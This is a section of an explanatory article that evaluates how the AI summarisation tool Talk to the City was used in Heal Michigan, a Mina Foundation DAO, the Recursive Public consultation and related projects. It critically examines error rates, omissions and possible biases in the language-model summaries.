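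This answer is reasonable as long as users are only looking for ideas, since a good suggestion about vaccines is just as good if only one person makes it. It is harder to apply to the Tokyo strategy because, according to Nishio, the large number of comments about tourism helped to justify a new field. The city accepted letters as well as posts on X, so it probably heard from some people who avoid social media, but not from those who had no interest in answering.

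Repeated submissions are another weakness. Anno told HuffPost Korea that one person can currently send many opinions to Mirai Gikai, the party's website for explaining and commenting on bills. He plans to fix this by linking the site with My Number. The identity check would stop one person from posing as many, but commenters would still be self-selected. He also said that opinions from the site had led to questions in parliament and that the government's answers had influenced policy, though he gave no example.

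Nishio had a different complaint when he and Anno discussed the campaign in September 2024. He said that people who looked at a scatterplot had nowhere to discuss it together. They could post on X with the campaign's hashtag and hope that someone noticed, but otherwise they only received information, as they would from television. By contrast, when he and Anno saw a cluster about audio data on a map, they began an excited conversation about people's rights over recordings of their voices. Nishio sees the map as a way to start such conversations, which he considers the purpose of the exercise.

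Nishio had hoped for a repeating cycle, in which people see what others wrote, think again and send better comments, but the campaign lasted only a few weeks and offered little chance of that. Anno agreed with the criticism, and the deliberation platform he proposed for Digital Democracy 2030 was meant to let large numbers of people discuss policy online. The AI Interview app publishes each interview anonymously, so people can read one another's reasoning, but each participant talks only to a machine, so the app doesn't resolve Nishio's criticism by itself.

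## Other uses: former prisoners in Michigan, a blockchain foundation and an international consultation on AI

Outside Taiwan and Japan, AOI's partners had less power to act on a report than a ministry or a city government. They included an activist group in Michigan, a foundation that governs a blockchain, and a British think tank with a grant from OpenAI. Their material ranged from hour-long interviews to votes without explanations, and the reports varied in detail accordingly.

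### Heal Michigan

Silent Cry is a nonprofit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families. Its director, Shawanna Vaughn, wanted to tell their stories in more depth than ordinary reporting does. According to Turan and McKenzie, Silent Cry and AOI planned a report that would let viewers hear people describe their own lives, and that activists could show to lawmakers and possible allies.

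Twelve people from Michigan took part in video interviews between 8 July and 7 August 2023. Ten had been in prison, many for more than ten years. (Turan told Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that there were 13 participants, all from Detroit, but the published paper gives 12.) They talked about the problems their community faced and what policies might help. The recordings total about eight hours.

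According to Nishio's summary of AOI's *Using AI to Give People a Voice*, staff transcribed the recordings and cut filler words and the interviewer's questions. They explained language models in non-technical terms, told participants that the transcripts would go to OpenAI's servers, and asked for consent to publish names and videos. The finished report linked each claim to the moment in the video it came from.

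Unfamiliar technology, finding work and housing discrimination were recurring problems. AOI's Gallagher recalled a man whose mother picked him up from prison. As they drove past a bus stop, the man saw someone who seemed to be talking to himself, presumably on a phone headset.

GPT-4 extracted 529 claims, about 44 per person. Each participant reviewed the report and flagged claims that were wrong, misfiled or out of place. They objected to 26:

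| Objection | Claims | Share of 529 | What AOI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should not be there (duplicates and other requests) | 15 | 2.84% | Removed them |
| Inaccurate summary | 7 | 1.32% | Corrected them |
| Filed under the wrong topic | 4 | 0.76% | Corrected them |
| Total | 26 | 4.91% | |

AOI reports an error rate of 4.91%. It corrected 11 of the claims counted as errors and deleted the other 15, some of them only because they repeated other claims. It calls the share of deleted claims, 2.84%, the revised error rate, which is confusing because those claims were no longer in the report. Participants also approved the corrected wording, so the finished report should have contained no claim that anyone still objected to.

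This is the best evidence of accuracy from any of the deployments, because the speakers know best what they meant. But the test was small, with only 12 participants. Six of them flagged nothing, perhaps because GPT-4 had summarised them perfectly or perhaps because they skimmed a list of 30 to 50 claims. One participant had AOI remove 5 of 37 claims, or 13.5%. The material was also fairly easy to summarise, with one person at a time talking about their own experience. Turan and McKenzie nevertheless cite the 5% figure when they recommend language models for summarising large-scale discussions in general, where no participants had checked the results in this way.

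Tang has said that the Michigan report "doesn't hallucinate these points". The review supports this in the narrow sense that GPT-4 invented no claims outright, but seven claims misstated what someone had said.

The error rate also does not count omissions. Participants could object to a claim in the report, but the review had no category for something the report had missed. One woman said she had done all the right things after leaving prison and still could not find housing. She moved into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the streets. Over the years she repaired it, and eventually the owner signed it over to her. Her story did not appear among the quotations about housing in any of the several versions of the report that AOI made.

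The early versions could reduce accounts like hers to "there needs to be better access to housing", which a reader could have guessed without watching any interviews. A person reading the transcripts would probably have put the house near the top. For a project meant to tell people's stories in depth, leaving it out seems a worse failure than the 26 flagged claims, but a report could omit it and still get a perfect score in the review. Turan and McKenzie acknowledge that GPT-4 was better at finding general themes than interesting details, and AOI hoped to improve this with a collection of ready-made prompts.

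GPT-4 also did not explain local terms that participants used, such as prison gerrymandering (counting prisoners as residents of the district where the prison stands) and good time credits (time off a sentence for good behaviour), which many outsiders would not understand. It used the word "convict" too, which the AI Objectives Institute lists as language that went against the community's norms.

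AOI showed an early version of the report at a Silent Cry event for Black August, an annual commemoration of Black political prisoners, where many guests found it new and compelling. One participant said that seeing his own interview in the report was emotional and made him feel recognised. Cozine Welch, a participant who works for two Michigan campaigns on criminal justice, called his involvement "profoundly insightful". People from outside the community said the video clips helped them understand more than the same words in a transcript. Turan told the Taiwanese ministry that people reacted much more strongly to Heal Michigan than to AOI's text-only reports.

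AOI collected these reactions itself, partly at an event for the cause, and many were to the videos, so a short documentary might have had the same effect. The tool added a way for viewers to go from a topic straight to the right moment in eight hours of film. Turan also used the interviews to find participants who disagreed on particular points and put them in touch, and he called the result "amazing".

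Vaughn describes the report as "where advocacy meets legislation to create change", but there is little evidence that it affected legislation. Turan told the ministry that the report had reached "the Congress people", and considered this a win because everyone could now point to the same document. He didn't say who these people were or what they did with the report, and Turan and McKenzie don't name any bill or policy that changed. The participants had mentioned pending legislation, but the report did not link to it, so a legislator moved by the videos would have had to find the relevant bills separately. Gallagher spoke of contacts in Ohio and New York who might help continue the work there.

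### The Mina Foundation

The Mina Foundation governs Mina Protocol, a blockchain project, and wanted a way for its members to decide on changes to the protocol. It was organising these decisions as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), in which members have influence in proportion to the tokens they own. Any member can submit a proposal, so there may be many to consider, and members have limited time. The foundation and AOI planned a process with four steps:

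1. A member submits a proposal on GitHub.
2. A small committee, drawn at random from members with relevant expertise, accepts the proposal as it is or revises it.
3. All voting members receive the proposal and any revised version through a bot on the chat platform Discord. They vote on whether each version is acceptable and explain their reasons. Talk to the City shows the votes and groups the reasons by topic.
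4. If nearly everyone is in favour, the proposal passes, and if nearly everyone is against, it fails. If members are divided, the committee revises it and they vote again. A second divided vote means rejection.

The votes decide the outcome, so the report would be most useful after a divided vote, when the committee has to work out what people objected to.

AOI tried the tool on governance suggestions from the foundation's board members before the full process launched. The report separated positive from negative views and covered six areas relevant to the decision. Turan and McKenzie thought the topics were distinct and the claims clear. But the quotations were often too short to convey anyone's reasoning about technical or economic questions.

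The main problem was that members wrote little. Fewer than half responded, and many of those voted without giving reasons, so the report had fewer topics and far fewer claims than other reports with a similar number of respondents. Turan and McKenzie do not say how many members responded. They kept the report confidential to protect the foundation's discussions, so outsiders cannot judge it.

They attribute the short answers to weak incentives. The people in Michigan knew their interviews might improve policies that affected their daily lives, and the AI Assembly participants in Taiwan were talking to others in person, whereas Mina's members were filling in a survey. AOI suggests that a chatbot could draw out longer answers by asking follow-up questions. That might well help with members who vote without explaining themselves, but would do less for the majority who did not respond at all.

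Turan and McKenzie argue that DAOs are particularly well suited to the tool, partly because a model can read comments quickly when there are many proposals. The prototype does not support that argument very well. When most members write one line or nothing, a person can read all the comments in an afternoon, and the paper's recommendations list sparse data as a poor fit for language models.

Their other argument is that a model is more neutral than a person at reading the members' comments and telling everyone else what they say. A member who does this learns more than the others about what people think and can influence how the others see the debate. An outside analyst has no stake at first, but might become interested in the project and join. A model cannot join and gains nothing from any outcome.

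Bias can also arise without incentives. Turan and McKenzie fear that training leads models to soften offensive opinions. If so, a model might turn an angry accusation against the board into a mild request for transparency. It would also tend to make the same mistake with every member's comments, whereas several human analysts would make different mistakes.

Someone also has to run the tool, and controlling the prompts gives that person much of the influence that Turan and McKenzie did not want any single member to have. They concede that a model is not "an objective frame of reference". Members could check the operator's work if they had the prompts and the full comments. Even then, it is unclear how to interpret the report alongside token-weighted votes, because the report counts claims, and a member with very few tokens can write as many comments as one with thousands.

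### Recursive Public

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. One team brought together vTaiwan, AOI and the British think tank Chatham House. vTaiwan and Chatham House had proposed the project ahead of that year's AI summit in Britain, hoping to present the findings to leaders. They called it Recursive Public because the results of each discussion were supposed to feed into the next, as they thought AI changes too fast for a single consultation.

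The main account is *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023), written by the team itself. A product page of the AI Objectives Institute lists one of its co-authors, Bruno Marnette, as team lead for Talk to the City.

According to mySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024), the opening question was what should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys AI. A later discussion was about what principles should guide AI on subjects such as women's rights and LGBTQ rights, where human rights may conflict with local law or culture, and whether AI should give different answers in different places.

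Devine and colleagues list an international group of 528 people, a youth group of 327 and a Taiwanese group of 212, or 1,067 in all. Elsewhere they write that "700+" people took part in the digital consultations. They don't explain the difference, though some people may have signed up and never voted. The international group came from 52 countries, but 52% of its members were from the UK. About 65% were men, and 52% worked in or around AI. The team followed vTaiwan's practice of getting the relevant parties into the discussion and did not seek a representative sample.

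Participants wrote statements and voted on them in Polis. According to Cui, the data for the Talk to the City report came from the English-language international discussion and was entered into the tool mainly by Chatham House staff. Polis had not divided these voters into very distinct groups, perhaps because people with different politics can share priorities when the question is so open. The team therefore used the scatterplot version of Talk to the City to group the statements by meaning.

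Of the 389 statements, the team kept the 250 that had more than five votes and the same answer from more than 75% of voters. Readers could then filter the map by level of consensus, which they cannot do with a report made only from comments.

The map had nine clusters. Three were about nature or the environment: using AI to fight climate change and poaching, giving weight to animals and ecosystems, and reducing AI's energy use. The other six covered equality, international governance, geopolitics, democracy and security, the power of AI companies and governments, and digital rights. Participants opposed a world government or a single global agency for AI, but wanted a permanent international forum. They agreed, by 83 votes to 4, that civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community should all be involved in global regulation.

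Devine and colleagues conclude that people broadly agreed about digital rights, power and AI's environmental impact, and that geopolitics, security and international governance were "notably more divisive". The second conclusion is hard to interpret because the team had already removed the most divisive statements. The map highlights statements with at least 90% consensus and at least ten votes, so a "divisive" cluster was apparently one where more statements had 75% to 90% consensus or fewer than ten votes. The sharpest disagreements would be among the 139 statements that the team left out.

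The tool's labels also needed editing. Its proposed labels for two of the clusters were "AI and Environmental Sustainability" and "AI in Environmental Sustainability and Conservation". After looking at the words that distinguished the two clusters, the team renamed them "Conservationism" and "Techno-environmentalism". An analyst wrote all the descriptions in the published account by hand, and the team acknowledges that another analyst could have reached different conclusions. One cluster probably combined two subjects, democracy and cybersecurity, which were far apart on the map.

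For the narrower question, the team gave the youth group's results to Claude, Anthropic's language model, without using Talk to the City. Claude sorted 54 statements into three themes and gave totals for each. No theme had more than 104 disagreements, but 195 people disagreed with a single statement, that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even if the country does not respect human rights, so the totals cannot be sums of the votes. Devine and colleagues report "strong alignment" between Claude's summary and the analysts' own. That may be true of the themes, but the team should have checked the totals.

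Devine and colleagues acknowledge that no decision depended on the consultation, and contrast it with earlier vTaiwan projects that contributed to decisions by Taiwan's parliament. They recommend that OpenAI stay in touch with the participants and that a follow-up consultation address one concrete decision by an AI company.

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes Recursive Public as one of several projects designed to find proposals with support across polarised groups. It says the team's discussions revealed both interest in using AI to improve democracy and caution about how much power to give AI systems and their developers. OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for collecting public input and using it to shape its models, and said it would run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. It later confirmed that it had formed this team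 and that the team grew out of the grant programme. The programme as a whole thus had some effect on OpenAI's organisation, but neither account attributes a change in a model or policy to the priorities on the Recursive Public map.

### Unions and former US civil servants

The abstract of Turan and McKenzie's paper lists labour union decision-making as a current application, but the paper contains no union case study, and its conclusion lists unions as a case AOI planned to explore in the following months. GainForest has an adapted copy of the code, but this does not show that the group has used it to consult anyone.

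The more recent Departure Dialogues project resembles Heal Michigan. In 2025 the POPVOX Foundation, a nonpartisan US nonprofit, and several partners invited federal employees who were leaving the government to say what Congress should know about the programmes they had worked on. Participants could record a self-guided video interview or fill in a written questionnaire, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Departure Dialogues Project*. AOI connects Talk to the City with the project, but Nextgov's *Inside the effort to connect Congress with the feds enacting its policies* (2026) says only that the organisers used AI to synthesise the answers and find patterns, so it is unclear how much of the analysis the tool did.

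The findings, published in May 2026, came from 50 people who had lost their jobs the year before. Many complained that Congress keeps adding requirements and seldom removes any. Vikki Stein, who had worked at the US Agency for International Development for 30 years, said that each reporting requirement was reasonable in itself, but that together they took staff away from checking whether programmes worked. Others criticised the Paperwork Reduction Act, which can make it harder for agencies to ask the public for feedback.

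Such details rarely reach Congress because employees usually lack permission to talk to it about their work. The 50 were volunteers, and people who had just lost their jobs may have been more critical than their former colleagues, but a legislator can check a complaint about a particular law regardless of who makes it. The organisers published an index of the legislation concerned; a similar index would have been useful to Heal Michigan's viewers. They also published a report on their methods, hoping that congressional committees would use the same process when they next renew a programme. Nextgov's article appeared a week after the release, too early to know whether any committee had done so.
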